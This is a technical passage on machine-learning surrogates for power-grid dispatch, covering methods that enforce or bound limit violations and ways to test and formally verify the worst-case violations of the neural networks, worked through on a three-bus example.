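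Developers can leave room for a prediction's error instead of correcting the prediction. On the three-bus network, suppose they create the training data with a limit of 79 MW on line A-C instead of 80. The solver then assigns 87 MW to A and 63 MW to B, at a cost of 4,890 euros an hour. If the model predicts 3 MW too much for A, A produces 90 MW and the line carries exactly 80. The margin therefore prevents overloads from errors of up to 3 MW at A and adds 90 euros an hour to the cost. An error of 5 MW would still overload the line.

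Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, turned this idea into a method with a guarantee for DC problems. They reduce each positive limit e by the same proportion η:

$$\hat{e} = e\,(1 - \eta)$$

Lowering the limit on A-C from 80 to 79 MW corresponds to an η of 1.25%. The method has three steps:

1. **Find the largest possible margin.** If the limits are too tight, some loads no longer have a permitted dispatch. The software searches the whole range of loads for the one that leaves the least room.
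2. **Choose the size of the neural network.** The software calculates the worst violation of the tightened limits that a network of a given size would produce after training to minimise it. If this exceeds the margin, the software doubles the width of the network and tries again.
3. **Train on the worst cases.** After an initial round of training, the software searches for the load that causes the largest violation. It solves the tightened problem for loads near that one, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the network. It repeats this until the worst violation fits within the margin.

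The three-bus network shows why the range of loads matters in the first step. Suppose each generator can produce at most 150 MW. At a load of 180 MW, A has to supply at least 30 MW, and line A-C carries at least 70 MW. Developers could therefore tighten the line's limit by up to 12.5%. At 195 MW, A has to supply at least 45 MW, which puts 80 MW on the line, its full limit. That leaves no room for a margin, so a model covering that load cannot use this method.

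Zhao and colleagues report that, on test grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses, every dispatch was permitted and the average cost was less than 0.19% above the optimum. The model was up to 228 times faster than a conventional solver. These results held under both light and heavy loads. Heavy loads are a harder test because they push more quantities to their limits.

The guarantee covers only the loads, ratings and layout for which the developers trained the model. If a line's rating changes or an element goes out of service, they have to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues cite a scheme of this kind that took more than a week to train for a 300-bus system. The method also needs a proven upper bound on the model's worst violation. A solver can provide one for linear constraints even if it stops early, but Zhao and colleagues warn that for AC constraints the calculated value may be lower than the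 true worst violation, so a model could appear safe when it isn't.

### Models that always respect some limits

Some models can't produce a dispatch that violates certain limits, whatever they have learned. Chen and colleagues propose one such design, End-to-End Learning and Repair (E2ELR), which ensures that a dispatch balances supply and demand, stays within generator limits and meets reserve requirements. Reserves are spare generating capacity that operators keep available in case a generator fails.

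The neural network first predicts each generator's output as a fraction of its maximum, so every output is within its range. A repair layer then compares total output with demand D. If there is a shortfall, it raises every generator by the same fraction η of its unused capacity:

$$\eta = \frac{D - \sum_g P_g}{\sum_g P_g^{max} - \sum_g P_g}$$

If there is a surplus, the repair layer lowers all outputs by the same percentage. Whether it corrects a surplus or a shortage, supply then equals demand and no generator exceeds its maximum. The correction takes only simple arithmetic, so the network can train with the layer in place.

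A second layer ensures that there is enough reserve whenever any dispatch can provide it. Chen and colleagues give an example with two generators, each with a capacity of 1 and able to provide up to 0.5 in reserve. Demand is 1.1 and the required reserve is 0.8. The first generator starts at 0.15 and the second at 0.95, so the second has only 0.05 to spare and the total reserve is 0.55. The layer moves 0.25 of output from the second generator to the first, which brings the outputs to 0.40 and 0.70 and the reserve to exactly 0.8.

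E2ELR doesn't guarantee that line flows stay within their limits. Suppose the neural network predicts 90 MW from A and 50 MW from B on the three-bus network, and each generator can produce up to 150 MW. The total is 10 MW short of demand and the generators have 160 MW of spare capacity between them, so the repair raises each generator's output by a sixteenth of its spare capacity. A then produces 93.75 MW and B produces 56.25 MW, which puts 81.25 MW on line A-C. The repair overloads the line by raising A's output, which had been predicted correctly.

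Chen and colleagues discourage overloads with a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt, based on the prices that the US grid operator MISO uses. They note that US market software also treats thermal limits as soft constraints, which it can exceed at a high cost.

With self-supervised training, the average gap to the optimum ranged from 0.19% to 1.68% across the six grids. The largest gap was on the French grid, which is more congested than the others. Training took less than an hour, and the trained model could solve about 25,000 cases a second for the largest systems on a single graphics processor. A conventional solver would need more than a day on a single processor core to solve that many.

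The reported gap includes the penalty for overloads, so it partly reflects them. With the same penalty in euros, a dispatch of 93 and 57 MW on the three-bus network would have a gap of 29%, while one with only 0.1 MW too much from A would have a gap of about 1%. Small average gaps therefore suggest that large overloads were uncommon, but they don't rule out rare ones. The researchers also averaged the gaps with a shifted geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight than an ordinary average.

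A model that is guaranteed to meet the hard constraints can still recommend a poor dispatch. Chen and colleagues also tested LOOP, which uses a geometric mapping to convert the neural network's output into a permitted dispatch. It never violated a hard constraint, but with self-supervised training its optimality gaps were between 32 and 53%, because training stalled at poor solutions.

These models guarantee only the constraints included in the problem they solve. The economic dispatch problem in these tests had no constraints for outages or voltage. On the three-bus network, a dispatch of 90 and 60 MW would satisfy it, even though losing line B-C would overload line A-C. Chen and colleagues left repair layers for line limits, outages and AC problems to future work.

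### Why the AC equations are harder

When the predicted dispatch supplies too little power, E2ELR's repair layer takes a weighted average of that dispatch and one with every generator at its maximum. Both dispatches respect the generator limits, and because those limits are linear, any weighted average of the two does too.

AC solutions don't have this property. In the earlier example with 150 MW and 100 Mvar of load at bus C, the AC equations have two solutions for the voltage there, 0.944 and 0.096 pu. Their average, 0.52 pu, doesn't satisfy the equations. No operator would run a grid at 0.096 pu, but an AC optimal power flow problem can also have several good dispatches that are far apart. If the training data pairs similar loads with different dispatches, a model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict something in between, which may be expensive and violate the grid's limits.

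*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a basic obstacle to predicting AC solutions directly, which is that a neural network gives one answer for each input, while the problem may have many. Developers could in principle train the network to output all the solutions, but nobody can list them all for a realistic grid.

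Balancing supply and demand is also more complicated in the AC model. The DC model only requires generation to equal load, but in the AC model generation must also cover losses, which depend on the voltages and currents that result from the dispatch. A repair layer can't add up the loads and divide the difference between load and generation among the generators, because changing their output changes the losses and therefore the total they have to supply. Ajeyemi and colleagues note that correction methods for linear constraints exist but don't apply to AC optimal power flow.

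### Learning one safe step at a time

Ajeyemi and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple solutions by training a network to predict the next small adjustment instead of the final dispatch. Their method builds on safe gradient flow, which moves the settings towards lower cost but slows down as a voltage or current approaches its limit.

Let u be the present settings of the controllable equipment and C(u) their cost. The method chooses a rate of change z by solving a small optimisation problem. With only the upper voltage limit included, this is

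$$\min_z \; \lVert z + \nabla C(u) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Gamma_v z \le \beta\,(V^{max} - V)$$

The cost falls fastest in the direction −∇C(u), so the objective keeps z as close to that direction as possible. The matrix Γ<sub>v</sub> contains estimates of how much each setting affects each voltage, and β controls how quickly a voltage may approach its limit. The full problem has similar constraints for low voltage, line currents and the equipment's own limits.

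The same rule can limit the flow on line A-C. When each generator produces 75 MW, the line carries 75 MW, which is 5 MW below its 80 MW limit. Suppose the rule lets the flow use up at most a fifth of the remaining room in each step. The software can then raise A by 3 MW in the first step, which brings the flow to 76 MW. The next step can add only 0.8 MW of flow, and later steps add less and less, so the flow approaches 80 MW without exceeding it. If the line started at 82 MW, the flow would have to fall by at least 0.4 MW in the first step.

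This small problem has a single solution that changes continuously with the inputs, which makes it much easier for a neural network to learn. The neural network predicts the adjustment from the present settings, the measured voltages and currents, and the limits. It doesn't need the loads, which are often hard to measure across a distribution grid.

The prediction is still not exact. By "practical feasibility", Ajeyemi and colleagues mean that the violation has a calculable ceiling, not that it is always zero. For high voltage, the ceiling is

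$$V^{max} + \epsilon_v + 2E_v + \frac{\lVert \Gamma_v \rVert}{\beta}\,\epsilon^{NN}$$

where ε<sub>v</sub> is the largest measurement error, E<sub>v</sub> the largest error in the linear voltage estimate, and ε<sup>NN</sup> the neural network's largest error. Suppose the measurement error is 0.001 pu, the linear estimate is off by up to 0.002 pu, and the last term comes to 0.0005 pu. With a limit of 1.05 pu, the voltage could reach 1.0555 pu. Developers who want to keep it below 1.05 pu could train against a limit of 1.0445 pu instead, as in the method of tightened limits.

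The ceiling holds only if the settings start close enough to a locally optimal solution, the small optimisation problem has a solution at every step, and the neural network's error stays below a known maximum for all inputs in the training region. The experiment instead measured the network's average error on test cases, so it supports the method but does not establish the ceiling's numerical value. The method also constrains voltages only at nodes that the operator monitors.

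Ajeyemi and colleagues simulated a 93-node distribution network with 84 solar inverters and data at 10-second intervals. Without control, high solar output caused overvoltages that made inverters disconnect. The learned method kept voltages close to or below 1.05 pu, with brief excursions slightly above it that they consider well within what distribution utilities tolerate. A neural network they trained to predict the complete AC solution resulted in many more overvoltages.

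Each adjustment took 0.0026 seconds on average, compared with 0.116 seconds for solving the small optimisation problem exactly. The conventional solver IPOPT took 0.771 seconds, about 297 times as long as one adjustment, but it found a full AC solution in that time. The researchers do not report how far the cost of their settings is from the optimum, so it is unclear how much the method's caution raises the cost.

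### Constraining a reinforcement-learning controller

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on violations alongside the reward. If r is the reward at each step and c measures the violation, training seeks

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

where d is the permitted total. PPO-Lagrangian, which still overloaded lines in the *PowerZooJax* transmission task, is the counterpart of dual training for a surrogate. It shares the same weakness, since the constraint applies to an expected total and not to each action.

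A stronger approach is to correct each action before execution. The controller proposes an action, and software uses projection to replace it with the closest action that it predicts will keep the grid within its limits. In the three-bus example with 100 Mvar of reactive load, suppose the controller proposes leaving both generators at 1 pu. The voltage at C would be 0.944 pu, below the limit of 0.95 pu. The smallest equal increase that brings C up to the limit raises both settings to about 1.006 pu.

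In the voltage-control experiment in *PowerZooJax*, controllers did not adapt to a narrower voltage band. A correction step could help because it takes the latest limits as an input. It would start adjusting the controllers' actions as soon as the band changed, without retraining.

Correcting the controller's actions requires a model of how each action affects the grid. If that model underestimates the effect of reactive power, for example, the corrected action can still break a voltage limit. Developers also have to include the correction in training. Otherwise the controller earns rewards for actions that the software has changed, and may keep proposing actions that need correcting. Safe gradient flow, which normally follows the direction that lowers cost, can provide the correction if the software uses the controller's proposed change instead and keeps the same constraints on voltage and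 current.

### Using a prediction to start a solver

Developers can also use a model's prediction only as a starting point, or warm start, for a conventional solver. The solver improves the prediction until it finds a solution that respects the limits. If the prediction is poor, the solver usually takes longer, but its result still has to satisfy the same limits.

A related method predicts which limits will bind. On the three-bus network, the model would only have to predict that line A-C will be at its limit. The software could then solve two equations:

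$$P_A + P_B = 150, \qquad \frac{2P_A + P_B}{3} = 80$$

The answer is exactly 90 and 60 MW, with no prediction error in the outputs. If the model wrongly predicts that the line has spare capacity, the software leaves out the line's limit, and the cheapest solution is then 150 MW from A, which overloads the line by 20 MW. The software therefore has to check the limits it left out and solve again if any are exceeded.

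The table compares these methods. The figures for DC3 and for projection come from tests with self-supervised training and no reserve requirements.

| Method | Tested on | Guarantee | Cost above optimum | Remaining violations | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise dual training | AC, 30–300 buses | None | 3.3% on 179 buses | Worst case 10% on 179 buses, 247% on 300 | One prediction and a power flow |
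| Completion and correction (DC3) | DC, 300–30,000 buses | None after a fixed number of steps | 0.7–2.8%, including penalties | Imbalance in up to 94% of cases | Typically 10–30 times slower than other networks on large grids |
| Projection after training | DC, 300–30,000 buses | The limits in the projection, if a solution exists | 3.2–20.6%, including penalties | Line overloads possible | About 3,000 times slower than E2ELR's repair |
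| Tightened limits | DC, 30–300 buses | All DC limits for the chosen loads | Under 0.19% | None | Up to 228 times faster than a solver |
| Feasible by construction (E2ELR) | DC, 300–30,000 buses | Balance, generator limits and reserves | 0.19–1.68%, including penalties | Line overloads possible | About 25,000 cases a second |
| Learned safe gradient flow | AC, 93 nodes | A ceiling on violations, under several assumptions | – | Brief voltages slightly above 1.05 pu | 297 times faster than a solver, per adjustment |
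| Constrained reinforcement learning | DC, 118 buses | None for a single step | – | Overloads in 5.9% of steps | – |
| Solver with a warm start | – | All modelled limits, if the solver converges | As for the solver | Within the solver's tolerance | Depends on the solver |

A solver with a warm start is usually the better choice for a single dispatch that an operator will carry out. According to Chen and colleagues, conventional software typically solves an economic dispatch problem in a few seconds, while many markets send new targets only every few minutes. Even on the 93-node network, IPOPT took less than a second of each 10-second interval. Ajeyemi and colleagues argue that IPOPT also needs measurements of every load, which take time to collect. Their method therefore has a practical advantage where those measurements are missing, which matters more than its shorter computing time.

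A surrogate's speed matters more when operators need to study many possible futures. Chen and colleagues estimate that a real-time risk assessment would require solving hundreds of thousands of dispatch problems within seconds, far more than conventional solvers can handle. An error in one of these cases doesn't send a wrong command to a generator, but errors in the same direction could make the grid look safer than it is. Operators can use the surrogate to find the most worrying cases and then re-solve them with conventional software.

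A warm start may help least when the grid is under stress. Zhao and colleagues note that under heavy load, when many limits bind, earlier learned methods lost much of their speed advantage because they needed time-consuming corrections. A warm start can also lose its speed advantage if the prediction is far from a permitted solution. For AC problems, the solver can also fail to converge or stop at a dispatch that is more expensive than necessary. The operator can at least see when the solver fails to converge, whereas a surrogate returns numbers even when they don't describe a permitted dispatch.

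## Testing and proving how large a violation can be

Most of the methods in the last section reduce violations without ruling them out, so developers still have to find out how often a trained model breaks a limit and by how much. They can run the model on many test cases, which can cover almost any condition but may miss rare failures. They can also calculate a worst-case bound, which is a size that the violation is proven not to exceed for every input in a stated range. This bound can be far larger than any violation the model would actually produce.

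### What to measure

A test should record how often violations occur, how large they are, how long they last and where they are.

How often a model violates limits depends on whether we count limits or recommendations. On a grid with 500 limits, a model that breaks one limit in every recommendation still respects 99.8% of limits. An operator needs to know the share of recommendations with at least one violation, which in this case is 100%.

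Averages can hide serious individual cases, as the tests by Giraud and colleagues on the 300-bus grid showed. Test results should therefore include the maximum violation and a high percentile, such as the level that only one case in a thousand exceeds.

Duration matters because conductors take time to heat up. On the three-bus network, an overload of 20 MW for six minutes and one of 4 MW for half an hour both add up to 120 megawatt-minutes. Under the heating assumptions used earlier, the first pushes line A-C past its emergency temperature of 100 °C after about five minutes, while the second never heats it that much. Voltage excursions can be dangerous in less than a second, so a test that checks only once every five minutes would miss them.

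The way to correct a violation depends on where it occurs, since software can correct a generator setting directly but not a line flow. Violations can also be concentrated in a few places. For one of Giraud and colleagues' 118-bus surrogates, the proven worst-case violation was below 0.5% of the generator's capacity for more than 70% of generator limits, but almost 11% for one generator.

Each of these measurements also has to cover the grid after an outage. With 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B on the three-bus network, losing either line A-B or line B-C would overload A-C. A different dispatch could have avoided the overload after losing A-B, but not the one after losing B-C. Recording avoidable and unavoidable violations separately helps distinguish the model's errors from weaknesses in the grid.

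Testers also need a rule for cases where the power flow doesn't converge. If they leave these cases out, the results may omit the worst recommendations.

### Designing the tests

Developers usually set aside some of the cases they generated for training and test the model on those. This shows whether the model has learned the kinds of cases it was meant to learn, but not how it performs under conditions the case generator never produced. Four other kinds of test help cover those conditions.

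The extreme loads tested should include high demand everywhere, high demand in one region with low demand in another, and very light demand, which can push voltages up. Active and reactive power should vary separately, because the most harmful combination isn't always obvious.

Testers can keep some outages and maintenance layouts out of the training data for use in testing. They should also vary the line ratings.

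**Replay of past days.** The model receives the state estimates that the control room had at the time, including their errors, and engineers calculate what each recommendation would have done to the grid. The test data should be whole days or weeks that the developers did not use for training. If they split five-minute snapshots at random, a test case from 10:05 may be almost identical to a training case from 10:00.

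During **silent running**, the model runs alongside the control room on live data, and software stores its recommendations without showing them to operators. This reveals problems that don't appear in clean historical files, such as late measurements and changed equipment names. It also shows whether the model produces answers in time.

Neither replay nor silent running tests how a model performs after its own earlier advice has been followed, because the grid at 10:05 reflects what the operator did at 10:00, not what the model recommended. For a controller that acts repeatedly, testers also need a simulator in which each action changes the next state.

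### What a clean test result can show

Suppose a model produces no violations in n independent tests that represent its future use. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

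For 5,000 tests, p is about 0.06%. A system that makes one recommendation every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so this rate would mean about 63 violations a year. One violation in the 5,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.095%, or about 100 violations a year. To support a claim of less than one violation a year, the model would have to pass about 315,000 tests without a failure.

Two assumptions behind this calculation often fail. The first is that the snapshots are independent. Five thousand snapshots taken five minutes apart cover only 17 days. If conditions hardly changed within each day, the snapshots would contain little more information than 17 separate tests, and finding no violations in 17 tests still allows for a violation rate as high as 16%.

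The tests must also represent future use. Suppose the grid is under severe stress 1% of the time. About 50 of 5,000 random tests would fall in those hours, and even if none of the 50 showed a violation, that would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.8% when the grid is under stress. Testers can get a tighter bound by running thousands of cases from the stressed hours alone and reporting the result separately.

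The calculation also puts no limit on size. The next violation could be a 1% overload or one that trips the line.

### Searching for the worst case

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures because most tests cover ordinary conditions. An optimiser can search for bad inputs instead. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues used this approach in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) to test neural networks that decide which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. They searched for the loads, wildfire risks and settings at which the network's decisions would force the control room to disconnect the most customers, even after operators adjusted the generators as well as possible.

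The comparison used grids of 14, 24 and 118 buses, with four neural networks for each. Loads could vary by up to 25% in either direction. For every network, the search found a worse case than any of 100 random samples. On the 24-bus grid, its worst case had 2.6 to 3.6 times as much disconnected load as the worst sample, and on the 118-bus grid 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. The search itself took between 1 and 31 seconds, although the largest network had almost 10 million parameters.

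The optimiser tended to raise active loads and lower reactive ones. This is surprising because more reactive load usually makes it harder to supply customers. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive load led the neural network to switch off more lines. A tester who raised every load would probably not have tried this combination.

One hundred samples is a small comparison set, and the researchers also replaced any sample for which the calculation had no solution. On the 118-bus grid, this happened when the largest networks switched off many lines at once, so the random results may leave out some of the most drastic decisions. A search of this kind also can't prove that it has found the worst case, so it gives only a minimum for the damage the model can do, while a safety guarantee needs a maximum.

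### A neural network as an optimisation problem

A proof is possible because a common type of neural network is a set of linear equations with an on-off switch at each neuron. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU).

A surrogate with a single neuron is enough to show the method on the three-bus network. Let the load D at C vary from 90 to 150 MW, which is 60 to 100% of its nominal value. The cheapest permitted dispatch takes everything from A up to a load of 120 MW, and 240 − D megawatts from A above that. Suppose training has produced this slightly wrong version, in which h is the neuron's output and B supplies the rest of the load:

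$$h = \max(0,\; D - 126), \qquad \hat{P}_A = D - 2.5h$$

At loads of 90, 120 and 150 MW, the surrogate gives exactly the solver's answer. A test at those three loads would find nothing wrong. The flow on line A-C is

$$F_{AC} = \frac{2D - 2.5h}{3}$$

and at a load of 126 MW it reaches 84 MW, 4 MW over the rating.

To prove that no load produces a larger overload, software replaces the neuron with a binary variable b, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

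$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge D - 126, \qquad h \le 24\,b, \qquad h \le D - 126 + 36\,(1-b)$$

The numbers 24 and 36 come from the range of loads, because D − 126 lies between −36 and 24 over that range. The constraints force h to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal D − 126 when b is 1. Maximising the overload F<sub>AC</sub> − 80 under these constraints is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with both continuous and whole-number variables. The solver returns an overload of 4 MW and the load of 126 MW that causes it. If it stops early, it can still give a valid ceiling on the overload, but one that may be higher than the true maximum.

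Venzke, Qu and colleagues introduced this approach for surrogates that predict DC optimal power flow solutions in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). They trained networks with three layers of 50 neurons on grids of 9 to 300 buses, and varied each load from 60 to 100% of its maximum. The table compares the largest line overload in the 100,000 training and test cases with the worst case from the mixed-integer program. Each figure is an average over five networks.

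| Grid | Largest overload in the data (MW) | Calculated worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 buses | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 buses | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in each test case averaged 1.35 MW. The calculated worst case was almost 400 times that average and 33 times the maximum over 100,000 cases. Over all grids, and counting generator limits as well, the calculated worst case was on average 6.7 times the largest violation in the data. On the 57-bus grid, by contrast, the calculation found that no load in the range could overload a line.

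Many of the worst cases involved the slack generator. It makes up the difference between the load and the predicted output of all the other generators, so errors in those predictions add up there. In the three-bus example, B has this role.

The worst cases lay at the edge of the load range, so Venzke and colleagues recalculated them over narrower ranges without retraining. When they restricted every load to between 68 and 92% of its maximum, every worst case they examined on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of its original value. Developers can reduce the worst case by training a model on a wider range of loads than they will allow it to handle in use.

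The calculation took a few minutes per network on a laptop, partly because the researchers fixed the on-off state of every neuron that had been in the same state in all 100,000 cases, which was more than half of the neurons. This leaves a gap in the proof, because an untested load could switch one of those neurons, and the calculation would not cover that load correctly. A stricter version would fix a neuron only after proving that it can't switch for any load in the range.

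### Bounds for larger networks

Each neuron that can be on or off doubles the number of combinations, so the mixed-integer program can become too slow to solve for large networks. AC power flow adds products and squares, which make the problem even harder. Bound propagation avoids the binary variables by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. CROWN is the best-known family of these methods.

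In the three-bus example, a ceiling on the flow requires a floor under h, because h has a negative sign in the formula. Any line h = s(D − 126) with a slope s between 0 and 1 never rises above the neuron's true output. Substituting it gives

$$F_{AC} \le \frac{2D - 2.5\,s\,(D-126)}{3}$$

The right-hand side is linear in D, so its maximum is at one end of the load range, and the software can find it without an optimiser.

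| Slope s | Ceiling on the flow (MW) | Ceiling on the overload (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 4 |

All three ceilings are valid, but only the last is exact. Basic CROWN chooses the slopes by a fixed rule. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them to lower the ceiling, and here it would find the slope of 0.8. With many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs accumulate, and even the best slopes usually leave the ceiling too high.

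Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into parts. In the example, the software can treat loads below and above 126 MW separately. The neuron is always off in the first part and always on in the second, so each part is exactly linear and both give a ceiling of 84 MW. β-CROWN applies this to networks with many neurons, and GenBaB extends it to functions such as the squares in the power-flow equations. *E-Globe* (2026), a paper on a newer verification method, explains that the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons that can switch. Software therefore tries to discard most parts early. For a minimisation problem, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes dropping any part whose proven lower bound is above the value of the best solution found so far.

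The combined tool, αβ-CROWN, checks whether a stated limit holds for every input. To turn these yes-or-no answers into a number, Giraud and colleagues use a binary search. For the three-bus surrogate, it could start from the ceiling of 20 MW and proceed as follows:

1. The software tests whether the overload is always at most 10 MW. It proves this, so the ceiling falls to 10.
2. It tests 5 MW, which it also proves.
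3. It tests 2.5 MW and finds a counterexample, the load of 126 MW with an overload of 4 MW. The worst case must now lie between 4 and 5 MW.
4. It tests 4.5 MW, proves it, and continues until the remaining interval is small enough.

If a test runs out of time without a proof or a counterexample, the search moves on to higher values and leaves the ceiling unchanged. The final ceiling is still valid, but a high one can mean either that the model can cause large violations or that a test ran out of time.

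### Training a surrogate to have a low ceiling

Giraud and colleagues used these bounds both during and after training. For each combination of their two designs and four grids, they trained an ordinary network and one with an extra penalty, making eight pairs.

An ordinary penalty depends on the violations in the training cases. The extra penalty is the average proven ceiling on violations across all the limits, calculated with basic CROWN over the full range of loads, so it also covers loads outside the training data. Because the ceilings come from simple arithmetic, training can adjust the network's weights to lower them.

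For the voltage-predicting design, the researchers introduced the penalties in stages. During the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, the network learned only from the solver's answers and the ordinary penalties. The researchers then added ceilings on voltages and line currents to the training objective, and after 300 passes they added ceilings on generator output. The order matters because generator output is calculated by multiplying voltages and currents, and the ceiling on a product is much tighter when both factors have narrow ranges.

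After training, αβ-CROWN calculated a ceiling on how far each type of limit could be violated. The table gives these ceilings for the voltage-predicting design, in pu, next to the largest violations in the 5,000 test cases.

| Grid and limit | Test maximum, ordinary training | Test maximum, training with bounds | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
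| 57 buses, voltage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 57 buses, line flow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.96 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses, voltage | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 118 buses, line flow | 0.00 | 0.04 | 8.25 | 0.61 |
| 300 buses, voltage | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 300 buses, line flow | 0.13 | 0.36 | 5.28 | 0.71 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| 793 buses, line flow | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.33 | 2.12 |

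The best result is on the 57-bus grid, where training with bounds reduced the ceiling on line-flow violations to zero. On the 793-bus grid, it cut the ceiling on voltage violations from 53.0 to 0.35 pu. That is still three and a half times the width of a normal voltage band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu, and it would allow a voltage of 1.40 pu. Giraud and colleagues say the figure might have to fall further before widespread use.

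A ceiling of 53 pu is about 50 times the normal voltage, but the largest violation in tests of the same network was 0.01 pu, so most of that ceiling probably reflects loose bounds. Training with bounds can therefore lower a ceiling either by making the network safer or by making it easier to analyse. Giraud and colleagues argue that their networks learned the permitted states more precisely, but the test results are mixed. The largest voltage violation fell on two grids but rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu on the 793-bus grid. The largest line-flow violation rose on the 118-bus and 300-bus grids and fell slightly on the 793-bus grid.

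The true worst-case violation for the 793-bus network lies between the 0.05 pu found in testing and the proven upper bound of 0.35 pu. More computing time might narrow this interval, since each search ran for at most 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. Time isn't the only problem, though, because the upper bounds for the voltage-predicting networks stayed well above zero even when the researchers made the range of loads very small. They attribute this to the nonlinear equations that convert voltages into power and current.

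Ceilings on generator output also remained high. On the 793-bus grid, training with bounds lowered the ceiling for active power from 3,820 to 4.66 pu, or 466 MW at the usual 100 MW per unit. Giraud and colleagues consider this less serious because software can reduce generator settings to their limits, although this shifts output to other generators and changes the line flows.

Training with bounds increased training time by at most 42% for the voltage-predicting design. On the 793-bus grid, the time rose from about 20 to 28 hours. The cost of the dispatches moved closer to the solver's on the 793-bus grid and further from it on the 300-bus grid.

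### The design that cannot be fully verified

For the design that predicts generator settings, Giraud and colleagues could calculate ceilings only for the settings themselves. Training with bounds lowered the ceiling on voltage violations at the generators from 2.83 to 0.09 pu on the 793-bus grid, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. Narrowing the range of loads also brought nearly all of these ceilings close to zero.

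A power-flow solver computes the line flows and the remaining voltages by repeating its calculation until the answer stops changing. The software therefore has no fixed formula through which to propagate bounds, so it cannot prove how large a line-flow violation can be. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line-flow violation in testing rose from 1.20 to 1.77 pu after training with bounds, which penalised only violations of generator limits.

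One of the two designs balances power exactly but offers no proof for line flows. The other allows a proven ceiling on how far each limit can be violated, but its predicted voltages don't quite match the loads. Training with bounds worsened this mismatch on the 793-bus grid, lowering the load-by-load match from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The ceiling applies only to the predicted voltages, which differ from those the generator settings would produce on a real grid.

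This is a more serious limitation than the looseness of the bounds, because more computing time can't remove it. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for proven bounds on the power-flow solution itself, which would let them verify the design that balances power.

### What a proof covers

A proof holds only for a particular neural network, range of inputs and model of the grid. On the three-bus network, the proven ceiling of 84 MW on line A-C under the surrogate's dispatch assumes that all three lines are in service. If the rating of A-C drops from 80 to 76 MW on a hot afternoon, that ceiling still holds, and operators can raise the ceiling on the overload from 4 to 8 MW without a new proof. But if line A-B goes out of service, the proof no longer applies, because everything A produces has to take line A-C. At a load of 126 MW, the surrogate assigns all of it to A, and line A-C carries 126 MW,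 an overload of 46 MW at its normal 80 MW rating.

A proof of N-1 security needs a separate calculation for each outage. Proofs based on DC power flow, such as those of Venzke and colleagues, leave out voltage, reactive power and losses.

The range of inputs can also be too wide. Giraud and colleagues verified a range in which every load varies independently between 60 and 100% of its nominal value. This includes a day on which half of the towns are at their minimum and their neighbours are at their maximum, although loads rose and fell together in the researchers' training data. The worst case may therefore occur under conditions that no real grid would experience. Venzke and colleagues' method can exclude such cases because it accepts any set of linear constraints on the loads. For example, developers could limit the difference between neighbouring towns. They would then have to ensure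 that a warning is given whenever the grid leaves the smaller range.

Computers also round numbers, while most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a verification tool and the software that runs the network can calculate slightly different outputs for the same input, so near a limit one may find a violation where the other finds none. The competition therefore tightened its rules and now checks every claimed counterexample on a fixed software version. For a grid, these rounding errors are tiny compared with measurement uncertainty, and a small margin on each limit should cover them. An error in the verification software would be harder to notice. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one.

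αβ-CROWN won the 2026 competition, in which the tools had to handle a variety of neural networks. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless call neural network verification an open problem.

### Newer work on outages and AC equations

In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) proved a different property, about outages. Their neural network predicts AC power-flow solutions for an intact grid. Losing a line changes the equations in the same way as a certain change in the power injected at the line's two ends, so they use the same neural network to predict the effect of an outage. The size of the change in power depends on the voltages after the outage, which are unknown at first. The software therefore starts with a guess at the voltages, calculates the change, uses the neural network to predict new voltages, and repeats until the voltages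 settle.

The voltages are certain to settle if each repetition shrinks the difference between any two starting guesses. Rahman and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes at the ends of each line. On a 118-bus grid, this limit was low enough to guarantee settling for 174 of the 177 lines they considered. The voltages also settled in tests of the other three, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

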